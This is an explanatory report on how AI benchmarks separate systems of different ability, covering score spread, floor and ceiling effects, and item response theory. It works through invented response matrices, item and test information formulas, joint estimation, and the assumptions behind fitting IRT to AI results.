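# Signal Bandwidth in AI Benchmarks: Score Spread, Floor and Ceiling Effects, and the Range of Task Difficulty

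## What a benchmark score is meant to separate

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers give the same tasks to several AI systems and compare their scores. Companies quote these scores when they release a model, and public leaderboards rank models by them. These comparisons rely on systems of different ability getting different scores. If the tasks are so easy that every system gets 98%, or so hard that every system gets 2%, the scores give very little information about which system is better.

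Each question or task in a benchmark is an *item*, such as a multiple-choice question, a programming problem with automatic tests, or a long job in a simulated office. The *response matrix* is a table of results with a row for each system and a column for each item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, treats this table as the common form of all AI evaluation data. In most benchmarks, an entry is 1 if the system solved the item and 0 if it failed, but some record a fraction, such as the share of repeated attempts that succeeded. The score is normally the average of a system's row, so a system that solves 300 of 500 items scores 60%.

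Real matrices vary widely in shape. The one for MMLU-Pro, a collection of ten-option exam questions, has 48 rows (models) and 12,257 columns (items), while the one for Terminal-Bench, in which systems do jobs at a computer's command line, has 128 rows and 89 columns. On tasks with many steps, a row represents a model plus its scaffold (the software around the model that handles tools, search and recovery from errors), and the scaffold can account for a good part of the score. Some cells may be empty. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest programming problems, grows over time, and the older models in its matrix never attempted the newer problems, so two row averages can cover different items.

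A model's rank can also depend on the marking rule. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, marked twelve models' answers to 406 questions about Indian financial regulation twice, once by strict comparison with a reference text and once by the verdict of another language model. The same answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked tenth under the strict rule and first under the other.

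### Five systems and ten items

Here is an invented response matrix, small enough to check by eye.

| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
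| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% |

All five systems solve items 1 and 2, and none solves items 9 and 10. The difference between two systems' scores is the sum of their item-by-item differences, divided by ten. An item that both systems solve or both fail adds zero to that sum, so items 1, 2, 9 and 10 add nothing to any comparison in the table. Without them, the order is the same and A still solves four more items than E. A's score rises to 83% and E's drops to 17%, but the gap widens only because it is divided by six items instead of ten.

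The same subtraction shows that a lead can depend on a single item. A beats B by ten points, but their results differ on only three items. A alone solves items 5 and 8, and B alone solves item 6. If A had failed item 8, the two systems would have tied.

If *k* of *n* systems solve an item, the item separates *k*(*n* − *k*) pairs, since each system that solves it differs from each system that fails it. Five systems make ten pairs. Items 3, 4 and 8 each separate four of them, items 5, 6 and 7 each separate six, and items 1, 2, 9 and 10 separate none. An item separates the most pairs when about half the systems solve it.

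Pall did this kind of count on the financial benchmark. All twelve models solved 143 of the 406 items and none solved another 5, so 148 items (36.5%) separated no pair of models. The average item separated about 15 of the 66 pairs. A band of 134 items, a third of the benchmark, accounted for 68.9% of all the separation. Pall had built the benchmark to cover a field of regulation, and concludes that expert effort to cover a field doesn't automatically produce a benchmark that can tell systems apart. The problem is milder in *EduArt* (2026), an art history test for language models, where every model answered the same 40 of its 871 items correctly. The usual check on an item, the correlation between getting it right and the total score, is undefined for those 40 because every model got them right.

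*Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Weiss, 2011) describes how designers of tests for people have traditionally kept items that about half the test-takers get right and usually deleted those that almost everyone gets right or almost everyone gets wrong. The resulting tests measure people near the middle well and everyone else badly.

AI systems also keep changing, which is a further reason to hesitate. "Adds nothing" applies only to the five systems tested. A sixth, weaker one might fail item 2, and next year's model might solve item 9. *GIM* (2026), which reports on a bank of 820 items, describes its hardest ones as an "above-frontier reserve". Every system tested fails them, so they contribute little to the current leaderboard, but they may start to separate systems once stronger models arrive. This holds only if the items are sound as well as hard,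 because an item with a wrong answer key also produces a column of zeros, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the matrix alone.

### The phrase "signal bandwidth"

The phrase "signal bandwidth" comes from Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), *ARC-AGI-2*, which introduced the second version of a benchmark of abstract puzzles on coloured grids. Brute-force search could solve a large share of the first version's hidden tasks, and able people could solve nearly all of them. One of six goals for the new version was a wider "signal bandwidth", meaning a wider useful range of scores, to distinguish systems with different levels of reasoning ability. The new version was meant to achieve this with tasks that cover "a carefully considered spectrum of difficulty" and fewer tasks with near-trivial solutions. ARC Prize's own summary, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), describes the purpose a little differently,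 as measuring the gap that remains before artificial general intelligence.

Chollet and colleagues present signal bandwidth as a design goal, not as a quantity. This report's working definition of signal bandwidth is *the range of ability over which a benchmark's scores separate systems to a stated precision*. Ability means a system's position on the scale that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

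A test's bandwidth depends on the precision required, so a bandwidth quoted without a precision is close to meaningless. Weiss gives the example of a 50-item test for people, with all its items of middling difficulty. For a person of average ability, the standard error (roughly, the typical size of the mistake in the estimate) is about 0.12, in units where the spread of ability in the population is 1. The error grows quickly as ability moves away from the average in either direction, and passes 0.50 for people 1.8 units above it. Someone who accepts an error of up to 0.50 would say the test works from about −1.8 to +1.8, while someone who needs 0.20 would report a much narrower band for the same 50 items.

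A similar idea appeared earlier in psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits. Weiss (1982), in *Improving measurement quality and efficiency with adaptive theory*, wrote that conventional tests have to trade bandwidth, the range of levels along a single trait, for precision. A closer match is *Describing the emotional exhaustion, depersonalization, and low personal accomplishment symptoms*, a study of burnout in 6,682 US physicians. It uses the term "precision bandwidth" and checks whether each questionnaire scale is reliable enough where the physicians' scores lie, with a reliability of 0.70 as the standard for comparing groups and 0.90 for individuals.

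In the older "bandwidth-fidelity" trade-off, which Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser described in 1957, bandwidth instead means how many traits a test covers. A broad measure predicts broad outcomes moderately well, while a narrow one predicts a specific outcome better. The closest question in AI is how many separate abilities a suite of benchmarks measures. *BenchScope* (2026) examined 22 benchmarks and found far less variety than their score sheets suggest. The Open LLM Leaderboard, for example, behaved as if it had roughly two independent axes. A suite could measure many abilities and still distinguish systems only within a narrow range of each.

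### Scale, size and validity

Nearly every benchmark reports scores on a scale from 0 to 100%, but it doesn't necessarily measure over that whole range. In the invented matrix, none of the five systems can score below 20% or above 80%, whatever happens on the middle six items. Real benchmarks can lose more of the scale. One part of Pall's benchmark asks whether two regulatory passages contradict each other, and the right answer is "No" for 53 of its 62 items. A program that always answers "No" therefore scores 85.5%, and the twelve models averaged only six points more, at 91.5%. At the low end of the scale, Chollet and colleagues generally treat scores under 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise.

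The number of items is misleading in a similar way. If we add ninety very easy items to the invented benchmark, for a total of a hundred, and all five systems solve them, A scores 97% and E scores 93%. The benchmark is ten times as long and the gap has shrunk from forty points to four, but there is no more evidence for any comparison between systems. Pall's benchmark has a nominal size of 406, but only 258 items separate any pair of the twelve models. Pall knew of no comparable benchmark that reports this figure, so readers can't work out how many items most published leads are based on. Extra items do help when their difficulty is near a system's level, because they make the estimate of that level more precise.

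Validity is a separate question of whether the benchmark measures the ability it is named for. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs. Its items come from a popular programming tutorial site, and the top models turn out to be the ones whose training data included that site. Such a benchmark could have excellent bandwidth in the narrow statistical sense, separating systems cleanly over a wide range, but adding items would only make it measure the wrong thing more precisely. The same textbook's *Conclusion* calls validity the hard part, since no purely statistical procedure can establish it.

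The two faults can occur together. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) examined how much of each ability the items in existing benchmarks require. The items in TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, which are all benchmarks of reasoning about time, covered only a narrow range of difficulty in that ability. In other benchmarks, the items varied widely in how much they required abilities that the benchmark was not supposed to test. If a benchmark has both problems, its scores may still spread out well, but the spread would come from the wrong ability.

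### Where on the scale the separation has to be

Which systems a benchmark needs to separate depends on the decision someone wants to make with it, and it rarely needs to separate all of them.

Two versions of a model that a developer is choosing between are probably close in ability, so the benchmark has to be precise at their level, and its behaviour at other levels hardly matters. *Signal and Noise* (2025) deals with this case, in which developers train small models and use their scores to make decisions about a large one, such as which training data to use. The spread of the models' scores on a benchmark was a poor guide to whether it led to the right choice, and the spread relative to the noise in the scores was a better one. This is why the definition of bandwidth includes precision.

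A benchmark meant to track progress over several years needs a wide range of difficulty, so that it can separate this year's models from last year's and still challenge future ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that the informative items are the ones near the frontier, and the frontier moves. Items that were informative in one year become trivial a few years later, when every serious system solves them. The benchmark therefore needs items well above the current best system's ability, including some that seem useless at release.

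A third use of a benchmark score is to show that a model falls below a safety threshold, such as the level at which it could give a novice real help with a biological weapon. If all the items are much easier than that level, a model just below it and a model just above it will both score close to 100%. If all the items are much harder, both will score close to zero, and the stronger model will look safe because the items are too hard. Only items near the threshold in difficulty can separate the two models, so how finely the benchmark ranks much weaker models doesn't matter for this purpose.

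These demands compete for the same items. McBride (1979), in *Adaptive Mental Testing*, a review for the US Army's personnel researchers, contrasts a "peaked" test, whose items are nearly equal in difficulty, with a "uniform" test, whose items cover a wide range of difficulty. The peaked test suits a yes-or-no decision at one cutoff but does poorly away from it. The uniform test works about equally well over a wide range, but nowhere as well as the peaked test at its best point. McBride thought the only ways to get both benefits were to make the test very long or to choose the items to suit each test-taker. A developer with a fixed benchmark of a few hundred items who wants to detect when models cross a danger threshold and also track progress over years would probably do better with two benchmarks.

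## Item response theory: how difficulty decides what an item reveals

The number of pairs of systems that an item separates, as counted in the invented matrix, describes that item only for that group of systems. Item response theory (IRT) also predicts results for untested systems, by putting systems and items on the same scale. Each system has an ability, θ, and each item has a difficulty, b. A formula turns the difference between θ and b into the probability that the system solves the item.

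Item response theory was developed for testing people. The psychometrician Frederic Lord published *A Theory of Test Scores* in 1952, the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a book on the simplest version in 1960, and Birnbaum's *Some Latent Trait Models* (1968) set out most of the mathematics below. The theory reached AI in earnest in 2016, when Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues treated 128 classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) as the test-takers and single data points as the items in *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*. The same year, for *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu had about 1,000 people label each of 180 sentence pairs to place language software on a scale of human ability. In 2021, Rodriguez and colleagues applied the theory to AI systems' answers on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark.

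### Rasch's model: difficulty alone

Rasch's model has one parameter per item:

P = σ(θ − b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

P is the probability that the system solves the item, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. P depends only on the difference between θ and b, and is 50% when they are equal. Raising b shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape.

The model is simpler when written in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are e^(θ − b), so each extra logit of ability multiplies them by e, about 2.7. Rasch wrote the odds as a ratio of two positive numbers, one for the person and one for the item.

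Harris (1989), in *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models*, gives two readings of the probability P that a test-taker of a given ability solves an item. If P is 0.47, then about 47 of 100 test-takers with that ability solve the item, or one test-taker with that ability solves about 47 of 100 similar items. Neither reading implies that one AI system, run 100 times on the same item, will pass 47 times, since it might pass every time or never.

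Suppose every item in a benchmark has difficulty 0. A system that improves from θ = 0 to θ = 1 raises its expected score from 50% to 73%, while one that improves from θ = 4 to θ = 5 goes from 98.2% to 99.3%. The odds of success grow 2.7-fold in both cases (from 1 to 2.7, and from 55 to 148), but the first system gains 23 points and the second gains 1.1. Gains are also small at the bottom, where moving from θ = −5 to θ = −4 raises the score from 0.7% to 1.8%.

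Because of this compression, it takes more items to distinguish the stronger systems. Each system has to attempt about 34 items for the expected gap between the systems at 0 and 1 to be twice its standard error, and about 760 for the gap between the systems at 4 and 5 to meet the same standard.

Rasch's model also assumes that the number of items solved contains everything needed to estimate θ, as Harris explains. Two systems that both solve 60 of the same 100 items get the same ability estimate, whichever 60 they solved. The same assumption is implicit in most leaderboards.

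### Discrimination

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

The parameter a sets how steep the curve is, with a slope of a/4 at θ = b. If a is 2, moving θ from 0 to 1 on an item of difficulty 0 raises the success rate from 50% to 88%. If a is 0.5, the same move raises it only to 62%. A steep item separates systems sharply but over a shorter stretch of the scale, and Harris lets the test's designer decide whether sharpness or range is more useful. Older papers, including Harris's, use 1.7a where this formula has a. With that factor, the logistic curve stays within 0.01 of the cumulative bell curve that Lord had used, so an a of 1 in those papers corresponds to 1.7 here.

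Birnbaum asked whether real items differ in discrimination, since Rasch's simpler model would do if they didn't. On five English tests that 3,805 people had taken, the correlation between getting an item right and the total score varied from item to item by at least five times as much as sampling error would produce. Items in AI benchmarks also differ in discrimination. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, and the discriminations within each benchmark varied about tenfold.

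Discrimination can also be negative, so that the curve slopes downwards and stronger systems do worse on the item than weaker ones. This usually points to a fault in the item. *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Rodriguez and colleagues inspected sixty SQuAD items and used negative discrimination to find annotation errors. The item with the most negative discrimination asked why demand for rentals decreased, and its reference answer was "demand for higher quality housing increased".

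When items differ in discrimination, the number of solved items no longer contains all the evidence. Birnbaum showed that the right total is instead the sum of the discriminations, a, of the solved items. In an extreme example with two items at a = 100 and two at a = 1, the possible totals are 0, 1, 2, 100, 101, 102, 200, 201 and 202, so the two weak items only affect the ranking of models that solved the same number of strong items.

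Difficulty doesn't appear in that total, so for systems that took the same items, solving a hard item earns no more credit than solving an easy one with the same discrimination. Solving the hard item and missing the easy one is rarer than the reverse, but by the same factor at every level of ability, so which of the two results occurs gives no evidence about θ. Where IRT ability and plain accuracy rank systems differently under this model, it is because the items differ in discrimination.

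### The guessing floor and the upper limit

A system that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. The three-parameter model, also Birnbaum's, puts a floor, c, under the curve:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

Birnbaum motivated the formula by supposing that a test-taker either knows the answer, with the probability given by the model without a floor, or guesses and succeeds with probability c. He added that the formula might fit even if this account is false.

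The floor raises the curve's lower limit from 0 to c and compresses the curve into the range from c to 1. At θ = b the success rate is now (1 + c)/2, or 62.5% with a 25% floor, so b is no longer the ability at which a system solves the item half the time. The slope at that point falls from a/4 to a(1 − c)/4.

The floor can be lower than one divided by the number of options when a tempting wrong option draws models away from the right one, as Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, dropped the floor for video games, since random play usually scores badly.

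Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, added a fourth parameter, d, which caps the curve below 1:

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

*Item Discrimination, Guessing and Carelessness Asymptotes* describes the cap as "carelessness" because even a very able student sometimes slips on an easy question. If c is 0.25 and d is 0.9, the success rate runs from 25% to 90% and is 57.5% at θ = b. Barton and Lord tried the model with the cap on four data sets. It raised the likelihood (how probable the observed answers are under the model) in only two of them and left the students' ability estimates generally unchanged. For AI systems, a low d can also be a sign of a wrong answer key.

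### How much one item reveals

The formulas so far give the chance of success when θ is known. A benchmark has to estimate θ from answers, and *item information* measures how much one answer helps. Birnbaum's definition compares how fast the expected result changes with ability to how much the result varies by chance. The derivation for a single item takes four steps.

1. The mark is 1 with probability P and 0 otherwise, so its average is P and its variance is P(1 − P).
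2. As ability rises, the average mark rises at the rate P′, the slope of the curve.
3. Information is the squared slope divided by the variance, I(θ) = P′² / (P(1 − P)).
4. In the two-parameter model the slope is P′ = aP(1 − P). Substituting this gives I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

Statisticians reach the same formula by another route, from the curvature of the log-likelihood, and call it Fisher information.

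The table gives its value at five distances between a system and an item, and the values for a steeper item and for one with a guessing floor.

| θ − b | Success rate, no floor | Information, a = 1 | Information, a = 2 | Success rate, a = 1, 25% floor | Information, a = 1, 25% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.018 | 0.001 | 26.3% | 0.001 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 0.105 | 0.071 | 33.9% | 0.028 |
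| 0 | 50.0% | 0.250 | 1.000 | 62.5% | 0.150 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 0.071 | 91.1% | 0.076 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.001 | 98.7% | 0.013 |

With a = 1, an item whose difficulty equals the system's ability provides 0.25 units of information. You would need 2.4 items two logits away, or 14 items four logits away, to get the same information. The formula has the same shape as the pair count *k*(*n* − *k*) for the invented matrix. Both are largest when success and failure are equally likely and fall to zero as either becomes certain.

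The steeper item gives four times as much information at its peak, but more than about 1.7 logits from its difficulty it gives less than the ordinary one. An item's information over the entire ability scale adds up to exactly a. Every item in Rasch's model therefore has a total of 1, and its difficulty determines only where on the scale the information falls.

When guessing sets a floor c on the chance of a right answer, an item's information is a²(Q/P)[(P − c)/(1 − c)]², where Q = 1 − P, according to RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistics language R. At θ = b with a 25% floor, P is 0.625, so Q/P is 0.6 and the squared term is 0.25. The information is 0.15a², down from 0.25a² without guessing, because a right answer is weaker evidence when a guess could have produced it. A hundred four-option questions at a system's level give about as much information as sixty questions that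 nobody can guess. At θ = b, the value is 0.083a² for true-or-false questions and about 0.20a² for ten-option questions.

A guessing floor reduces the information from hard items much more than from easy ones. Without the floor, an item two logits too easy or too hard for the system has an information of 0.105. The floor cuts this by about a quarter, to 0.076, for the easy item and by about three quarters, to 0.028, for the hard one, because most of the right answers to the hard item are guesses.

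### From items to a whole test

*Test information* is the sum of the information from all the items. Adding is valid because IRT assumes local independence, which means once we know a system's ability, its result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another. Ten questions about the same passage could easily break that assumption, since a system that misreads the passage may fail all ten.

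The standard error of an ability estimate is 1/√I(θ), where I(θ) is now the information of the whole test. Birnbaum derived this for tests with many items, so it is only approximate for short ones. With 100 Rasch items of difficulty 0, the test information at θ = 0 is 25 and the standard error is 0.20. The standard error is 0.31 at θ = 2 and 0.75 at θ = 4. Reducing it to 0.20 would take 238 such items at θ = 2 and about 1,415 at θ = 4.

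The ability estimate is less precise at θ = 4 than at θ = 0, even though the score is more stable at θ = 4. Over different sets of 100 such items, the score would typically vary by 5 points for the system at θ = 0 and by only 1.3 points for the system at θ = 4. But a one-logit change in ability moves the score by about 25 points around θ = 0 and by only about 1.8 points around θ = 4. Dividing the variation by the points per logit gives the standard errors of 0.20 and 0.75 logits.

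In classical test theory, the older approach, the standard error is a single number for everyone in a population, while in IRT it changes with the score but carries over to other populations. *Test and item information functions in dexter* (dexterities, 2018), citing a 1996 paper by Embretson, lists this first among the differences between the two theories.

The formula also gives the signal bandwidth, which is the range of θ over which the standard error, 1/√I(θ), stays below a required limit. For the 100 items of difficulty 0, that range is about −3.1 to +3.1 if the limit is 0.5, and about −1.9 to +1.9 if it is 0.3.

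Chance has a large effect on short-test scores, even when the items are at the right level of difficulty. Harris simulated answers to 14 items from test-takers whose abilities (θ) were known in advance. One with θ = −0.47 solved seven items, while a more able one with θ = 0.64 solved six.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Nobody knows θ or b beforehand, so both have to be estimated from the response matrix. Each estimate depends on the other, since an item counts as hard if able systems fail it and a system counts as able if it solves hard items. Birnbaum described a way to estimate both by guessing one set of values, estimating the other from it, and alternating until the values stop changing.

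The invented matrix from the previous section is small enough to illustrate this with Rasch's model. Only items 3 to 8 enter the calculation, because all five systems solved items 1 and 2 and none solved item 9 or 10. System A solved five of the remaining six, so its odds are 5 to 1 and its starting ability is the natural logarithm of 5, or 1.61. The same calculation gives starting abilities of 0.69 for B, 0 for C, −0.69 for D and −1.61 for E.

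Next, we set each item's difficulty b to the value at which the expected number of solvers, the sum of P over the five systems, equals the number that actually solved it. Then we hold the difficulties fixed and re-estimate each system's ability θ in the same way, so that its expected number of solved items equals its actual number. After a few rounds, the abilities settle at about 2.2 for A, 1.1 for B, 0.1 for C, −1.0 for D and −2.4 for E. The difficulties settle at about −2 for items 3 and 4, 0.65 for items 5, 6 and 7, and 2 for item 8.

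Neighbouring systems scored ten points apart, and the gaps between their estimated abilities range from about 1.0 to 1.4 logits, with wider gaps towards the ends. However, the standard errors are 1.0 logit or more, so the data don't clearly separate any system from its neighbour. Joint estimation with so few items also tends to exaggerate the spread of abilities.

A common variant, which Lalor et al. and Fonseca Rivera et al. both use, assumes that abilities in the population follow a bell curve. It estimates the item parameters by averaging over that curve, then estimates each system's ability. Both methods need a lot of data. Harris cites a recommendation of at least about 1,000 test-takers and 40 items for LOGIST, a program widely used at the time. Few AI benchmarks have results from anywhere near 1,000 systems, so their estimates are less certain.

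If a single fit covers all the items, systems that attempted different problems, like the older and newer models in LiveCodeBench, get comparable values of θ because the item response model accounts for how hard each system's items were. This also makes it possible to choose different items for each system.

### A scale without a natural zero or unit

If we add 10 to every ability θ and every difficulty b, the differences θ − b and the probabilities stay the same, so we couldn't tell from any response matrix which version is right. In the two-parameter model, we can also double every θ and b and halve every a without changing any prediction. We therefore have to choose the zero and the unit. The Rasch model sets the unit, the logit, by fixing a at 1 for all items, but we still have to choose the zero.

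By convention, the tested population usually has an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Land and Bikel add a penalty to the fit that pulls the models' abilities towards those values. On this scale, Lalor and colleagues explain, an ability of 1.2 means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the population used to estimate the items. Dropping the ten weakest models and refitting the benchmark changes the group's average and standard deviation, so the best model's θ can move up or down even though its answers are the same. Abilities from two benchmarks fitted separately are not directly comparable.

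Birnbaum noticed that we can choose any rising curve for a single item and let it define the ability scale. The data then determine the curves of all the other items. So the claim that an improvement from θ = 4 to θ = 5 is as large as one from 0 to 1 rests partly on the convention of measuring ability in log-odds, and a reader who finds log-odds unnatural can reject it. Whatever scale we choose, the compression of scores near 100% means that telling a 98.2% system from a 99.3% system takes about 760 items, compared with about 34 for telling a 50% system from a 73% one.

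### Items that everyone solves or everyone fails

The calculation left out items 1 and 2 of the invented matrix because the method can't estimate their difficulty. All five systems solved item 1, so its difficulty b would have to make the expected number of solvers exactly five. This requires every P to be exactly 1, but the logistic curve only approaches 1 without reaching it. Any value of b fits slightly worse than a lower one, so the estimate goes to minus infinity. For items 9 and 10, which nobody solved, it goes to plus infinity. The ability estimate is also infinite for a system that solves everything or nothing, and Harris notes that LOGIST could not give estimates in any of these cases.

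The data still limit the difficulty of such items in one direction. Item 1's difficulty is probably well below system E's ability, and item 9's is probably well above system A's, but the matrix doesn't show how far.

The estimate of discrimination can similarly grow without limit. Only A and B, the two strongest systems, solved item 7, so it perfectly separates the stronger systems from the weaker ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain that the best fit for such an item is a vertical step, which means that a is infinite. Perfect divisions arise easily by chance when there are few systems.

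Researchers handle these cases in three ways. The simplest is to delete the items. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 of their 20,986 items because every generative model had given the same answer, usually the correct one. The second is to limit the range of difficulty estimates, and Land and Bikel also kept all of theirs between −2 and 2. The third is to add a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing any data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put priors on both the item parameters and ability. With a prior, the estimate is always finite, but for an item that everyone solved, it depends heavily on the assumption.

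Fitted difficulties are therefore reliable only within roughly the range of ability that the tested systems cover. *GIM*, for example, has a reserve of problems that no current system can solve, and the response matrix would look the same whether those problems were two logits above the best model's ability or ten.

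## When item response theory fits AI test data and when it does not

Item response theory software will produce an ability for every row and a difficulty for every column of almost any table of zeros and ones. Those estimates, and the standard errors that define a benchmark's bandwidth, are trustworthy only if four assumptions are roughly true:

- A single ability lies behind the results on all the items.
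- Once we know a system's ability, its results on different items are independent.
- Each item has the same curve for every system.
- Enough systems have taken the test to estimate the curves.

### One ability

Researchers test whether a single ability explains models' results by looking at how results on different items correlate across models. If it does, one factor should account for most of the pattern. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, ran this check on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, with results from about 6,500 model entries. In high school psychology, the leading factor accounted for 64% of the variation and was nearly 13 times as large as the next one. In abstract algebra, it accounted for 26% and was only 1.7 times as large.

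High school mathematics looked about as bad, and 121 of its 270 items had a discrimination of zero, so stronger models were no more likely to solve them. This may be because the items were too hard for most models, rather than because mathematics involves several abilities. Among the items that did discriminate, the median difficulty was 2.3 standard deviations above the average model's ability, and models that are mostly guessing produce results with no common factor.

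Sometimes the extra factor is unrelated to ability. *bAbI Task 15* is a set of short deduction puzzles, such as "Wolves are afraid of mice. Emily is a wolf. What is Emily afraid of?" *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) grouped the puzzles by how models did on them, and the groups largely matched the puzzles' answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. A model that tends to answer "wolf" would score higher on about a third of the test without deducing anything.

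The same analysis found four factors in MMLU-Pro, which looked like multi-step quantitative work, recall, conceptual explanation and applying knowledge to cases. The factors did not match the subject labels, so two physics questions could belong mainly to different factors. GPT-5 proposed these tentative names after reading the top 100 items for each factor.

When a test mixes abilities, θ is a blend of them, and the blend can change along the scale. If the easy items test recall and the hard ones test multi-step reasoning, a one-logit gap mainly reflects recall near the bottom of the scale and reasoning near the top. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by giving each model a separate ability for each domain.

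For agents, it is also unclear how much of the ability θ belongs to the model and how much to the scaffold, because each row of the data is a model running inside a scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) splits each run's ability into a model part, a scaffold part and a part specific to the pairing. On 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model accounted for 88% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 8% and the pairing for 4%. The split was similar on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects, among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects. In the full set of 166 runs, 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so no statistical method can separate the two effects with much confidence.

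### Independent answers

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems systematically break the independence assumption. Theories of human testing treat errors as random slips, but a language model's errors also shift with the wording of a question, the formatting and the sampling settings, so one quirk can affect many items. Benchmark construction adds to the problem because each question usually has a single phrasing, and the same people or pipeline wrote all the questions. A model that handles their style poorly therefore loses marks on many items for the same reason.

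When items share a cause of failure, a test looks more precise than it is. For 100 Rasch items exactly at a system's level, the Rasch formula gives a standard error of 0.20. If the items come in ten groups of ten and the system always gets a whole group right or a whole group wrong, there are only ten independent answers, and the standard error is 0.63. The formula still gives 0.20 because it has no term for the grouping. Real dependence is milder, but the formula still understates the standard error, and a bandwidth calculated from it will be too wide.

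Jo and Wilson propose writing several phrasings of each question and treating them as one cluster in the analysis, which averages out some of the sensitivity to wording. They concede that no generator of phrasings can match the unknown range of ways people would naturally ask the question.

The systems must also be independent of each other, at least for estimating item parameters. Many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models. Takayama and Shimizu point out that asking one model the same question repeatedly reduces noise but doesn't add a new test-taker. A matrix with 6,500 rows may therefore contain far fewer independent systems.

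### The same curve for every system

If a model saw an item and its answer during training, its chance of success no longer depends on the item's difficulty in the way the curve requires. Differences between model families are less dramatic. When Takayama and Shimizu plotted ability against the average probability that models gave to the right answer in high school government and politics, the models fell into separate curved bands, one of them made up mostly of models derived from Mistral's. The families earned their credit on different items. Weighting each item by its discrimination made the bands nearly merge, but the fitting method more or less forces this, so it isn't evidence that the families behave alike.

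One way to check whether item statistics depend on a single developer's models is to drop those models and recalculate. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* did this with 122 models on 1,000 MMLU-Pro items, using two simple statistics: the share of models that solved an item and the item's correlation with the rest of the score. Both stayed fairly stable, so no single developer seems to determine which items look hard on that benchmark.

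### Few systems, thousands of items

The formula for the precision of an ability estimate also gives the precision of an item's difficulty. One system's answer to a Rasch item carries P(1 − P) units of information about that difficulty. If thirty systems all have abilities equal to the difficulty, and those abilities are known exactly, the standard error of the difficulty is 1/√(30 × 0.25), or about 0.37 logits. If the systems are clustered two logits above the item, the standard error is 0.56, and at four logits it is 1.4. Making the benchmark longer doesn't help, because each item still has only thirty answers. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the item parameters fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models.

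That is why a fit can be excellent for abilities and mediocre for items. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) fitted an IRT model to 17 language models that graded students' answers, then simulated data to test how well the method recovered known values. On one of its two datasets, the correlation between estimated and true values was 0.999 for the graders' abilities and 0.896 for the difficulties, with typical errors of 0.03 and 0.5 respectively. Discrimination is even harder to estimate. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to 29 models' answers on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The discriminations ranged from 0 to 5, the cap the analysis imposed, and one version of GPT-4o had an estimated ability of −1.8 with a very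 wide confidence interval.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, made the most systematic test of how much this matters. They took item parameters and distributions of ability from six widely used language-model benchmarks, so that their simulated benchmarks would resemble real ones. From these they generated response matrices under three common IRT models, where the true values are known, and ran four estimation methods on them across 18,000 simulated conditions. The methods were:

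- marginal maximum likelihood, the bell-curve method that Lalor and colleagues used;
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws a long series of plausible parameter values and summarises them;
- variational inference, which replaces the drawing with a simpler approximation that a computer can fit quickly;
- a neural pseudo-Siamese estimator, which trains one neural network for the models and one for the items. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, had applied this method to 12 models on 11 benchmarks.

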